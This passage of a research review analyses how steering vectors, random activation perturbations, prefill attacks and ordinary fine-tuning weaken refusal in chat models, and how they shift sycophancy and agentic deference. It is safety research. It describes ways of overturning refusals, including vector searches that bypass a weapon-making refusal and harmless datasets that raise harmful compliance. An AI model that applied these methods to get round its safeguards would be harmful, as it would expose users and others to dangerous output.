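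Averaging may explain the rest. Suppose random vectors turn 5% of refusals into full compliance, each moving the refusal score by 3 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The average over harmful prompts then moves by 0.15 points. If those prompts are a sixth of the total, the overall average moves by 0.025 points, far below the 0.10 that Ong and colleagues could detect. So a random vector can overturn a few refusals while leaving the substance of nearly every other answer unchanged.

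Random vectors overcame some refusals much more often than others. In Llama, they produced harmful answers to 13% of requests involving fraud or deception but only 0.1% of requests for sexual content. If the vectors all worked by moving the model along a single refusal direction, a vector that overcame a strong refusal should also overcome most of the weaker ones. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency of this kind, and success in one category poorly predicted success in another.

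However, averaging several random vectors that had each worked on the same request produced a vector that raised compliance with other requests about fourfold. Averaging cancels whatever the vectors don't share, so many of them must have had a weak component in common.

The models refused every request before steering, so a random vector could only lower the refusal rate. These results therefore don't show that refusal is more fragile than other behaviors. For comparison, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They gave two models philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion, and measured the log-odds of the answer that matches it. Gemma 2 27B agreed with the user 59.7% of the time, and ten random vectors lowered its log-odds by only 0.15 on average. Qwen 3 32B agreed 84% of the time, and random vectors lowered its log-odds by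 0.76 on average, although the effect varied a lot between vectors.

Random vectors reduced refusal when it was universal, reduced agreement when it was very common, and barely changed agreement when it was near 50%. This is what we would expect if noise pulls extreme rates toward the middle. The comparison is rough because the vectors in these experiments were not comparable in strength.

### Trait vectors and refusal

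A vector with a harmless purpose can also weaken refusal. *The Rogue Scalpel* also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, each a direction associated with a recognizable concept. Of these, 817 made Llama-3.1-8B comply with at least one harmful request, and one of the features that did so most often represents "brand identity". The average compliance rate was 4.6%, the same as for random vectors of the same relative length, though the two tests used slightly different layers. In a stricter comparison on one request, compliance was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with the features than with random vectors. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from adding a large vector of any kind.

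*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors built by contrasting examples to make a model follow instructions or format answers as JSON substantially increased the success of jailbreaks. The steering made answers less likely to start with refusal phrases and moved the representations of harmful prompts toward those of harmless ones.

The most systematic evidence comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues' *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). They tested six chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, four of them from the Qwen2.5 family. They built vectors for traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, using pairs of multiple-choice answers that differed only in whether they expressed the trait. They then steered the models at several positive and negative strengths and measured how often they complied with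 100 harmful requests, both as written and under two simple jailbreaks.

Harmful compliance rose by as much as 57 percentage points for some traits and fell by as much as 50 for others. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually below 15 points. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally increased compliance, as one might expect. Steering toward coordination with other AIs reduced it, which is harder to explain from the trait's meaning.

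The trait's overlap with refusal explained the pattern better. For each vector v, Li and colleagues computed its cosine similarity with the refusal direction r and fitted a line,

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r),

where the slope is the change in harmful compliance per unit of steering strength. Under one of the jailbreaks, similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variance among vectors in five of the models. In the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained 2%. The estimate of γ₁ was −193 in Qwen2.5-32B, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raised compliance by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular one. In Llama-2-7B, γ₁ was −37.

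Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. But they did not rescale the vectors to a common length, so the steeper lines could also arise if the vectors are longer in the larger models. The fits also use few points, apparently about nine vectors per model, judging by the correlation and p-value reported for Qwen2.5-3B.

Similarity to the refusal direction did not predict a vector's effect on refusal in other experiments. The 30 features that most often defeated refusal in *The Rogue Scalpel* had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 with that direction. Ong and colleagues found no reliable relation between similarity and effect, although they tested this only on Gemma-3-4B.

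These results can be reconciled. If every vector in a collection is nearly perpendicular to refusal, as most features are, then similarity to refusal varies too little to predict anything, and any harm the vectors do must come from something else about them. Model size may also matter, since the two models in which contrast-based vectors showed no relation have 3 and 4 billion parameters. Finally, Ong and colleagues scored how strictly models handled borderline requests without a jailbreak, not harmful compliance under attack.

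The audit also shows that refusal can increase when steering targets a different trait. Steering the Qwen models toward opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while steering toward self-awareness reduced them. Both vectors therefore changed how readily the models refuse in general, without changing how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This is good evidence that many trait vectors affect refusal, but the direction of the change depends on the vector.

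### Removing the part that overlaps with refusal

If steering vectors change refusal because they overlap with the refusal direction, removing that overlap should make them safe. Li and colleagues tested this by ablating the refusal direction from each steering vector, instead of from the model's activations, and steering with what was left. The average size of the change in harmful compliance fell by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B.

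That reduction is small, given that similarity to r predicted at least 85% of the variance. Several directions can control refusal, and the most likely explanation is that similarity to r is mostly a sign that a vector also overlaps with the others, which remain after the deletion. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may regenerate the deleted component.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used a wider set of attacks. They steered three models toward corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested them on plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. Removing the refusal direction again helped only partly. They then trained a replacement direction for each vector. The training favored refusing harmful requests, but the trait vector had to keep its intended effect and refusals of harmless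 requests could not increase. The table gives average compliance with harmful requests, in percent.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the refusal direction undid 45% of the increase in Qwen2.5-14B but only about 15% in the other two models. Removing the trained direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. With the trained direction removed, the vectors still changed the target trait, on average, 88% as much as the originals in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly more than the originals in the other models. The benefit extended to three kinds of jailbreak that the researchers had not used in training.

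Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm to safety is a separable part of the vector. The good trade-off supports this, but removing a trained direction can also add something new. If the direction lies at 70 degrees to a vector of length one, the subtraction keeps 88% of the original vector and adds a perpendicular component of length 0.32. Because the training rewarded refusal even above its normal level, some of the improvement might come from an added push toward refusal. A result from the Qwen models counts against this explanation. Subtracting the edited vector instead of adding it should turn a simple push toward refusal into a push away from it, but harmful compliance averaged below its unsteered level in both cases.

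Changing a model often affects refusal even when refusal isn't the target, but this can be avoided. A model's power-seeking can change by roughly the intended amount while refusal stays close to where it was.

The experiment also gives more evidence about starting rates. Under a jailbreak that forbids the usual wording of refusals, adding the original vectors raised harmful compliance by 21 to 27 percentage points in all three models. Subtracting them lowered it by 13 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 7 in Qwen2.5-14B, but raised it by 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's average compliance without steering was only 1.5%, so it had little room to fall. A researcher who tested only Llama could therefore conclude that steering always weakens refusal, even though in both Qwen models the effect depended on whether the vectors were added or subtracted.

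### One disposition to act

Different vectors also converge on behaviors other than refusal. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to steer five separate traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as it worked as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. The model could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap gave it 50 tasks under each of 36 conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

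Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls asked the user for help. At moderate strength, the autonomy vector reduced these requests from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The other vectors also made the model ask for help less often, whatever behavior they were meant to change.

Yap measured each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the spread of the data. A vector's specificity ratio is the size of its effect on the trait it was built to change, divided by the size of its largest effect on another trait. A ratio above 1 would mean that the vector changed its intended trait more than any other.

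| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Largest effect on another trait | Specificity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.40 |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.31 |

No vector reached 1. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no pairwise cosine above 0.09, so Yap concludes that separate directions lead to the same change in behavior, a shift from deferring to the user to acting independently. Most of these cosines mean little because they compare vectors from different layers, but the tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer and had a cosine of −0.07.

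The measurements exaggerate this convergence. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user for help and as deferential if it asked at least once, so each score determines the other. A run with no tool calls also counted as autonomous. The model made no tool calls in 38% of unsteered runs and, Yap reports, in 70% of runs steered with the risk vector. Much of that vector's apparent autonomy therefore came from the model not acting. Yap acknowledges that the risk and persistence vectors suppressed behavior without redirecting it.

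The table also shows that two of the five vectors had the opposite of the expected effect on their own measures. Adding the deference vector made the model ask for help less often, and adding the persistence vector made its runs shorter. This makes it hard to treat them as vectors for deference and persistence.

The convergence is more convincing for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors. At their best settings, all three led the model to act more on its own, though the actions differed. The autonomy vector increased code execution from none to 48% of tool calls, while the tool-use vector produced mostly web searches.

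A comparison with random vectors would show how much of the shift depends on these particular directions. Asking for help was the unsteered model's most common behavior, and the experiments on refusal and sycophancy suggest that large vectors tend to disrupt whatever a model does most.

### Role vectors and sycophancy

Kelkar and colleagues tested whether vectors not built to target sycophancy could reduce it. They took vectors for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge from the library that Lu and colleagues released with *The Assistant Axis*. Each vector is the model's average activation when playing the role minus its average activation as the default assistant. For comparison, they built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

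On average, the three role vectors reduced the log-odds of agreeing with the user 68% as much as the dedicated vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The absolute cosine between each role vector and the dedicated vector was below 0.17, so vectors with very different directions can have similar effects on sycophancy, as they can on refusal.

This is weaker evidence of spillover than it may seem, because the experiment targeted sycophancy, even though the vectors' origin had nothing to do with it. Kelkar and colleagues chose roles that should disagree with people and set each vector's strength using separate questions about sycophancy.

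The two models again differed in the comparison with random vectors. In Gemma, the critical roles reduced agreement by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than the average random vector did. In Qwen, the gap was 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations, and the dedicated vector did no better. Some of the 98% may therefore reflect how easily any disturbance reduces Qwen's agreement.

The experiment also tests whether moving the model away from its default character is enough to change sycophancy. All the role vectors point away from the default assistant, including those for the conformist roles of peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator. If leaving the default were enough to reduce sycophancy, steering toward these three roles should have reduced it too. In Gemma, doing so changed the log-odds by an average of only +0.03, so the effect in that model depended on the particular role.

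A role's name also doesn't reliably predict how steering with its vector affects sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues found that the scientist and contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma when they steered toward the role, but in Qwen when they steered away from it. If a disposition absorbed changes the same way in every model, the direction would not differ between the two.

Steering Qwen to agree less did not make it less accurate, at least on a very small test. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims while steering it with the skeptic or judge vector, and it gave the correct fact every time. With the devil's advocate vector, the AI grader could not resolve three of the answers.

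### Measuring many behaviors at once

Most of these studies cannot show that refusal changes before other behaviors, because they measured little else. Korznikov and colleagues measured only harmful compliance. Li and colleagues measured harmful compliance and refusals of harmless requests, and Li and Kasneci measured those two and the targeted trait. Similarly, Kelkar and colleagues measured little besides sycophancy, and Yap measured little besides tool use. Siu and colleagues measured more behaviors with SteeringSafety, but they chose its categories for their importance to safety. The study by Ong and colleagues, which measured 67 behaviors, is the best available evidence on what else changes.

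Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviors showed a reliable side effect, or 22 to 33 per vector. The typical reliable effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on the 1-to-4 scale, but a few were large. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for clear policy explanations raised the model's initiative by 1.09 points.

These effects were also concentrated. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's table of effects. It runs from short, punchy answers to answers in which the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and guides the user through each step. When Ong and colleagues gave every behavior equal weight, the participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of patterns, was 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled tables. Without equal weighting, it was only about 2.3, because a few behaviors with large changes dominated the estimate.

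Of the four suspected behaviors, length is the best candidate for absorbing the effects of steering, if it includes elaboration as well as word count. A vector's position on the main pattern correlated at 0.93 or higher with how much it lengthened answers. The judge's reaction to length does not seem to explain the main pattern, which accounted for more of the variance (71% to 76%) after the researchers adjusted every score for answer length. Overlap among the 67 behaviors doesn't explain it either, since the leading pattern in unsteered answers accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance.

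The judge's scores are a weaker point. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 prominent behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings met a preset standard for agreement on only four. Initiative and the use of examples, which feature in most of the strongest effects, were not among them. Scores from a judge in another model family closely matched the main judge's, so the pattern is probably real, but both judges may be using the same loose definition of "initiative".

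How much a behavior changed depended more on which behavior was measured than on which behavior was steered. The measured behavior explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of the effects, while the steered behavior explained 5% to 15%. This matches the claim's prediction that some behaviors are easy to move, whatever the researcher is trying to do. Some of the difference may come from how much room each behavior had to change.

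The direction of the change was much less predictable. Ong and colleagues predicted a new vector's side effects from the drift, which is each behavior's average change under all the other vectors. For the behaviors they could detect most reliably, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.26 with the measured effects, so drift made up a small part of the spillover. However, drift is hard to define for steering because reversing a vector roughly reverses its effects, so the average depends on which end of each trait the researchers call positive.

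Refusal did not stand out as elaboration did. In the two Gemma models, strictness of refusal ranked at the 27th and 48th percentiles for how strongly it followed the main pattern, and detection of harmful intent ranked near the 15th. Most of the spillover onto safety behaviors in these models came from other patterns. In Qwen2.5-7B, strictness of refusal ranked at the 79th percentile. Steering that makes answers more or less elaborate is therefore more likely to affect refusal in Qwen than in Gemma, which is evidence against a profile common to all chat models.

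In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Opposite effects like these occurred in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behavior reliably affected the other. A single scale underlying both behaviors could not produce this, because moving along it would always change them in the same direction or always in opposite directions. The cosine similarity between their steering vectors cannot predict it either, because it is the same whichever behavior is steered. In all three models, cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects.

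These measurements don't show that any behavior changes first. Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to each response to steering, and it matched most of the data well. On a straight line, a behavior starts to change as soon as the steering strength rises above zero, so the behavior that appears to change first is the one with the steepest slope or the most precise measurement. The line fitted poorly for 12% to 23% of the prompts where they tested it, more than the 5% expected by chance. Only in such cases could weak steering leave a behavior unchanged while slightly stronger steering changed it.

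## Why a small push can change some behaviors and not others

Most behaviors change roughly in proportion to steering strength, but some change much faster than others. The simplest theory of why uses the same approximation as before, in which a small change Δh in the activation changes a behavior's score B on one prompt (such as the log-odds of a refusal) by its dot product with a vector of sensitivities. That vector is the gradient of B, written g, and the dot product separates into three factors:

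ΔB ≈ g·Δh = ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ cos θ,

where ‖ ‖ means length and θ is the angle between g and Δh. The length of the push, ‖Δh‖, is the same for every behavior. The change therefore depends on how sensitive the behavior is, ‖g‖, and how well the push aligns with its gradient, cos θ.

### Sensitivity and alignment

Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. A random vector of length 10 is spread about evenly over all of them, so its component along any given direction is typically 10/√4,096 = 10/64, or about 0.16. A vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.2 to that direction has a component of 2.0, about thirteen times as much, even though the two are 78 degrees apart. A random vector would need a length of 128 to have a component that large. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues overcame refusals only with very large random vectors.

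High sensitivity can make up for poor alignment. A behavior thirteen times as sensitive as another would change as much under the random vector as the other would under the aligned one. Assistant-style behaviors might therefore change most because they are especially sensitive, or because researchers tend to build perturbations that point toward them.

The theory can also explain the opposite effects that Ong and colleagues found between thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty, because a behavior's steering vector and its gradient are different vectors. The effect of steering toward one behavior on another depends on the cosine between the first behavior's steering vector and the second's gradient. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and disclosure are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their gradients are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Steering toward thoroughness then raises disclosure by 0.5, while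 steering toward disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.5.

Many directions have almost no effect on any behavior. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with the Jacobian, a matrix of how fast each output changes with each number in the activation. The Jacobian has a large null space, a set of directions along which a small change leaves every output the same. Adding one of these directions to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect, which is another reason vectors with low cosine similarity can control the same behavior.

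A similar approximation works for fine-tuning. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, multiply a LoRA weight change by a strength s. On a given prompt, a layer's activation is then

h(s) ≈ h(0) + s·∂h/∂s,

with an error that grows with s². A light fine-tuning run therefore acts on that layer much like a steering vector, except that the vector differs from prompt to prompt. Kunda and colleagues averaged it over prompts, and the averaged vectors controlled behaviors more accurately than existing steering methods did. At a middle layer, though, this leaves out whatever fine-tuning does to the layers above, which can change g itself.

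### Curvature

The straight-line approximation fails where the gradient itself changes quickly. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this with what they call the steering Hessian. They start from a loss L(v), the average of −log p(y) over prompts, where v is the steering vector and y is a first token that signals the intended behavior. For refusal, y is "I", as in "I can't help with that". The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. Adding a further small vector u changes the loss by about

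∇L·u + ½ uᵀHu.

The second term grows with the square of u, so it is the same for u and −u. Suppose the slope along one direction is 0.1 and the curvature is 2. A push of −0.05 changes the loss by −0.005 + 0.0025 = −0.0025, a small improvement. A larger push of −0.5 in the same direction changes it by −0.05 + 0.25 = 0.2, which increases the loss.

Most of H usually comes from its Gauss-Newton term, which is α² times the average over prompts of

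Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J.

Here α is the steering strength, J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the next-token scores, and p lists the next-token probabilities. This term is large when the later layers amplify the steering direction and no single token has nearly all the probability. With only two possible tokens, with probabilities q and 1 − q, the middle factor is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. The same direction can therefore be sharp (strongly curved) on one prompt and nearly flat on another.

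Azizi and colleagues estimated H for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across these 36 conditions, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. They then steered with only the part of each steering vector that lay along the 15 directions with the highest curvature. In every condition, most inputs (53% to 100%) moved away from the intended behavior. For refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, every input did so at all three layers.

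This reversal is less striking because the random vectors used as a control also moved 60% to 86% of inputs the wrong way in most conditions. Only 17 of the 36 rates for the sharp directions exceed 86%. So the evidence that the sharp directions are especially harmful is good for refusal in Qwen and Llama, but weak for sentiment.

Sharp directions seem to disrupt a model more than they control it. Subtracting the sharp part of the refusal vector should have made the models comply. Instead, Llama refused every harmful request, and Qwen fully complied with only 2% and produced a lot of incoherent text.

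A small sharp component can reverse a steering vector's effect. The 15 sharpest directions accounted for 1% to 5% of each vector's squared length, compared with about 0.4% expected for a random vector. Adding the full refusal vectors to Qwen was meant to raise its refusal rate, but lowered it from 78% to between 36% and 44%. With the sharp component removed, the same vectors raised it to between 88% and 98%.

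A condition number is the ratio of a loss's largest curvature to its smallest. It compares directions within one task, so it can't show whether refusal is more sensitive than sycophancy. At layer 16 of Llama, it was 3,727 for sycophancy and 647 for refusal, but a high ratio may just mean that the smallest curvature is tiny. Multiplying a loss by ten would also make every curvature ten times larger without changing the ratio. The curvatures aren't comparable across tasks either, because each loss depends on a hand-picked token, and the one for refusal, "I", also begins many helpful answers.

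Activations also don't vary most along the sharpest directions. The 15 sharpest directions and the 15 with the most variation overlapped about as little as two random sets would. Lu and colleagues found the assistant axis by looking at how activations vary between roles, so its prominence in that variation doesn't mean a model's behavior is especially sensitive to it.

### Gradual and sudden changes

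Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that in a simplified language model, the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. Tests on eleven real models mostly showed the same shape.

A steady push in log-odds produces such a curve when we convert it to probability. The table compares a firm refusal with an opinion on which the model is evenly split. The refusal starts at log-odds of 4.9, the average Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

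| Push against the behavior (log-odds) | Refusal rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 48% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 27% |
| 3 | 87% | 5% |
| 5 | 48% | 1% |

A push of 1 nearly halves agreement but barely affects refusal. A push of 5 overturns about half of the refusals.

Length has no such threshold because it results from many small decisions about whether to stop. If a model has a 10% chance of stopping after each sentence, its answers average 10 sentences. A push of 0.1 against stopping lowers that chance to 9.1% and raises the average to about 11 sentences. The same push would overturn fewer than one in a thousand firm refusals.

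Models refuse some real requests more firmly than others, so the overall refusal rate should fall more smoothly than in the table, starting with borderline requests. Sycophancy on multiple-choice questions also has a threshold, which is the starting gap that Yao and colleagues measured. Tone and praise can vary throughout an answer, so they should change gradually, as length does.

General competence should change more slowly than any of these. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has no linear term in the steering strength. Training has brought it to a minimum, where the slope is zero. Halving a weak push therefore halves the change in a typical behavior but cuts the damage to prediction to a quarter. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that random vectors could break refusals while barely lowering Llama's exam scores.

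However, the same reasoning applies to humor and analogies, which training hasn't brought to a minimum or maximum either. So the fact that refusals change before exam scores isn't evidence that assistant-style behaviors change before other behaviors.

### The opening of a refusal

A small push can change whether a model refuses because the model chooses each token based partly on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how much depends on the first few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing its base model to start with similar phrases cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

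So the base model could already continue a refusal, and post-training mainly had to supply the opening. This suggests that, at least in this older model, post-training selected an existing behavior more than it created a new one. Qi and colleagues compared the base and post-trained models' next-token probabilities along harmful answers and found that the probabilities differed mostly in the first few tokens, which they call "shallow safety alignment".

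It also makes refusal quick to undo. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised harmful compliance from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The second pair of steps produced the largest increase in percentage points. In log-odds, the three increases were about 2.9, 2.4 and 0.8, so the first pair moved the model at least as far as the second. This training targeted refusal, so the change isn't spillover, but it shows how a threshold can make early changes look small.

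Safety training mostly changes the opening of a response. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because the base model already continues a refusal confidently once it is under way, so training has little left to correct. The training loss pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Their proof assumes that p approaches 1, but in the two Llama models they measured, p rose sharply after the opening and then leveled off around 0.5, which leaves a substantial push. Another reason, given by Qi and colleagues, may matter as much. People rarely write training examples in which a refusal follows a compliant opening.

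A push early in an answer restores refusal more often when it covers more than the first token. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, made Qwen2.5-1.5B begin its answers to harmful requests agreeably, then added a harmfulness direction to its activations over different parts of the answer's first twenty or so tokens. Adding it over the first half restored refusal for 42% of requests, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the first token alone restored 9%. The random control was noisy, since random vectors in a related test restored 14% on average but the most effective one restored 60%.

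In newer models, refusal still depends on how the response begins. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 models and found that forcing the start of the response could overcome refusal in every model family, and that larger models were generally no more resistant.

Training can change this, however. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that made unsafe tokens much less likely even at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to assess a request before committing to an answer, which moved the largest changes from the first tokens to the tokens around the decision. How early in an answer refusal is settled, and therefore where a small push matters most, depends on how the model was trained.

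### Searching for influential directions

Most steering experiments start with a behavior and look for its direction. Researchers can also start by finding directions with large effects, then check which behaviors change. This could be a fairer test of the claim, because it isn't biased toward refusal from the start.

One way to find the directions in which a small push matters most is to use the Jacobian J from an early layer to a later one. Its top right singular vector is the unit vector v that makes ‖Jv‖ largest, so a small push along v has the largest possible effect on the later layer. The next right singular vector has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

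If a few of these directions dominate, they would help explain concentration. By the chain rule, a behavior's gradient at the early layer is Jᵀ times its gradient at the later layer. Multiplying by Jᵀ enlarges the components along the strongest directions, so the gradients of unrelated behaviors would all shift toward the same few directions. This could also happen in a base model, and it would affect humor as much as refusal.

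In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand tested these vectors on Qwen3-14B using seven sets of questions about AI risks. The vectors steered the model more strongly than difference-of-means vectors. They nearly matched vectors from a slower nonlinear search on first-token scores, and did slightly worse than those vectors on full answers. This is fairly good evidence that the first-order theory is useful even for pushes large enough to change behavior.

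Ayyub and Strand used a single request for a phishing email to find vectors that overcame refusal, and these vectors also worked on some other categories of harmful request. They report that steering vectors were easiest to find on prompts with "decision forks". This fits the theory, since small changes in log-odds have the most effect when a model could go either way.

The LessWrong post that introduced the nonlinear search, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, shows that influential directions often do not stop a model from refusing. The author used one request for weapon-making instructions to train 32 mutually perpendicular vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, and most of them only made the model reword its refusal. The author singled out four, some of which made the model treat the request as part of a fantasy game. Subtracting one vector that had overcome refusal made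 the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes, so that vector seems to affect refusal in general.

These directions can produce fluent, consistent changes, whereas the sharp directions that Azizi and colleagues found mostly disrupted the model. Differences in method could explain this. Azizi and colleagues averaged the curvature of a single-token loss over 12 prompts, while the layer-to-layer methods can work from one prompt and let researchers select the vectors with interesting effects.

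Neither search shows that refusal is a model's most sensitive behavior, because both used prompts that normally produce a refusal. On such prompts, the most noticeable thing that can change is whether the model refuses. A better test would run the search on a broad sample of ordinary prompts and score every answer on a long list of behaviors.

### Predictions for concentration and priority

If the gradients of many behaviors are the rows of a matrix G and many perturbations are the columns of a matrix V, then the product GV gives, to first order, how much each perturbation changes each behavior. These changes may follow only a few independent patterns, either because the gradients share a few directions or because the perturbations do. Shared directions among the perturbations wouldn't support the concentration claim, since anyone could produce them by choosing similar steering vectors.

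Random vectors can distinguish between the two explanations because they are equally likely to point in any direction. If several hundred random vectors of equal length also produced a table with a low participation ratio, the concentration would have to come from the model. The random control by Ong and colleagues was far too small to test this.

The theory is less favorable to priority, because smooth behaviors all start to change at once and differ only in how fast they change. Weak pushes should visibly change length, borderline refusals and evenly balanced opinions, while firm refusals should visibly change only under stronger pushes. Priority could therefore hold for length but not for refusal. Researchers should record log-odds as well as refusal rates, because the log-odds of a firm refusal can fall a long way before the model complies.

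The most direct test would be to measure the gradients. For each behavior, a researcher could write pairs of answers that differ only in that behavior, such as one with hedging and one without, and define B as the difference between their log-probabilities. Backpropagation would then give the gradient g at any layer. Dividing each gradient's length by the spread of B across prompts would put the behaviors in common units. If the claim is right, refusal, sycophancy, hedging and length should have longer gradients than behaviors such as humor, and their gradients should lie mostly along a few shared directions.

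The researcher could then compare the predicted change, g·Δh, with the actual change under weak steering, a reworded prompt and a light fine-tuning run. If the prediction was accurate for steering and rewording but not for fine-tuning, the fine-tuning probably changed how the later layers respond.

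## Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Companies fine-tune chat models to make them better at some job, such as answering customers or writing code. If a few assistant-style behaviors absorb most changes, those behaviors should shift even when the training data are unrelated to them.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar collection of everyday instructions with answers, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average. They suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that training on helpful answers might have shifted the balance from caution toward helpfulness. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025)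 lists several similar findings, including one that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made it less safe.

### Which data weaken refusal

The bank-robbery example comes from a much larger experiment, which Cao and colleagues published in November 2026. They used LoRA to train eight chat models, from five families and with 8 to 32 billion parameters, separately on each of five harmless datasets. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which determine chance details such as the order of the examples, for a total of 120 retrained models. They produced another 18 by training two of the chat models on three of the datasets with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Every run lasted 200 steps and used 1,600 examples.

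Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. The table covers the LoRA runs on seven of the chat models, with 21 runs for each dataset.

| Training data | Content | Runs that weakened refusal | Median change in harmful compliance (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Everyday instructions | 21 | +22 | +11 to +58 |
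| Dolly | Everyday instructions | 18 | +22 | +2 to +57 |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 | +15 | +6 to +67 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3 | 0 | −3 to +35 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 | −1 | −6 to +4 |

The eighth model showed the same split between datasets, with smaller increases. Full fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets raised harmful compliance more than LoRA did, to between 41% and 84%.

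Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal every time, while fine-tuning on mathematics and medical questions mostly did not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal changes before other behaviors whatever the disturbance. In Gemma-3-12B, all six runs on mathematics and medical questions reduced harmful compliance, from 7.3% to between 1.7% and 5.9%. Refusal may still be the first behavior to change under instruction data in particular, but this experiment measured no other behavior that could have changed earlier.

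The results weaken the explanation that refusal changes only because noise pulls extreme rates toward the middle. Ministral-8B complied with 24% of harmful requests before retraining, so its rate could have moved either way. Retraining on Code-Alpaca raised it to between 77% and 92%. Noise alone would probably not push the rate so far past 50%.

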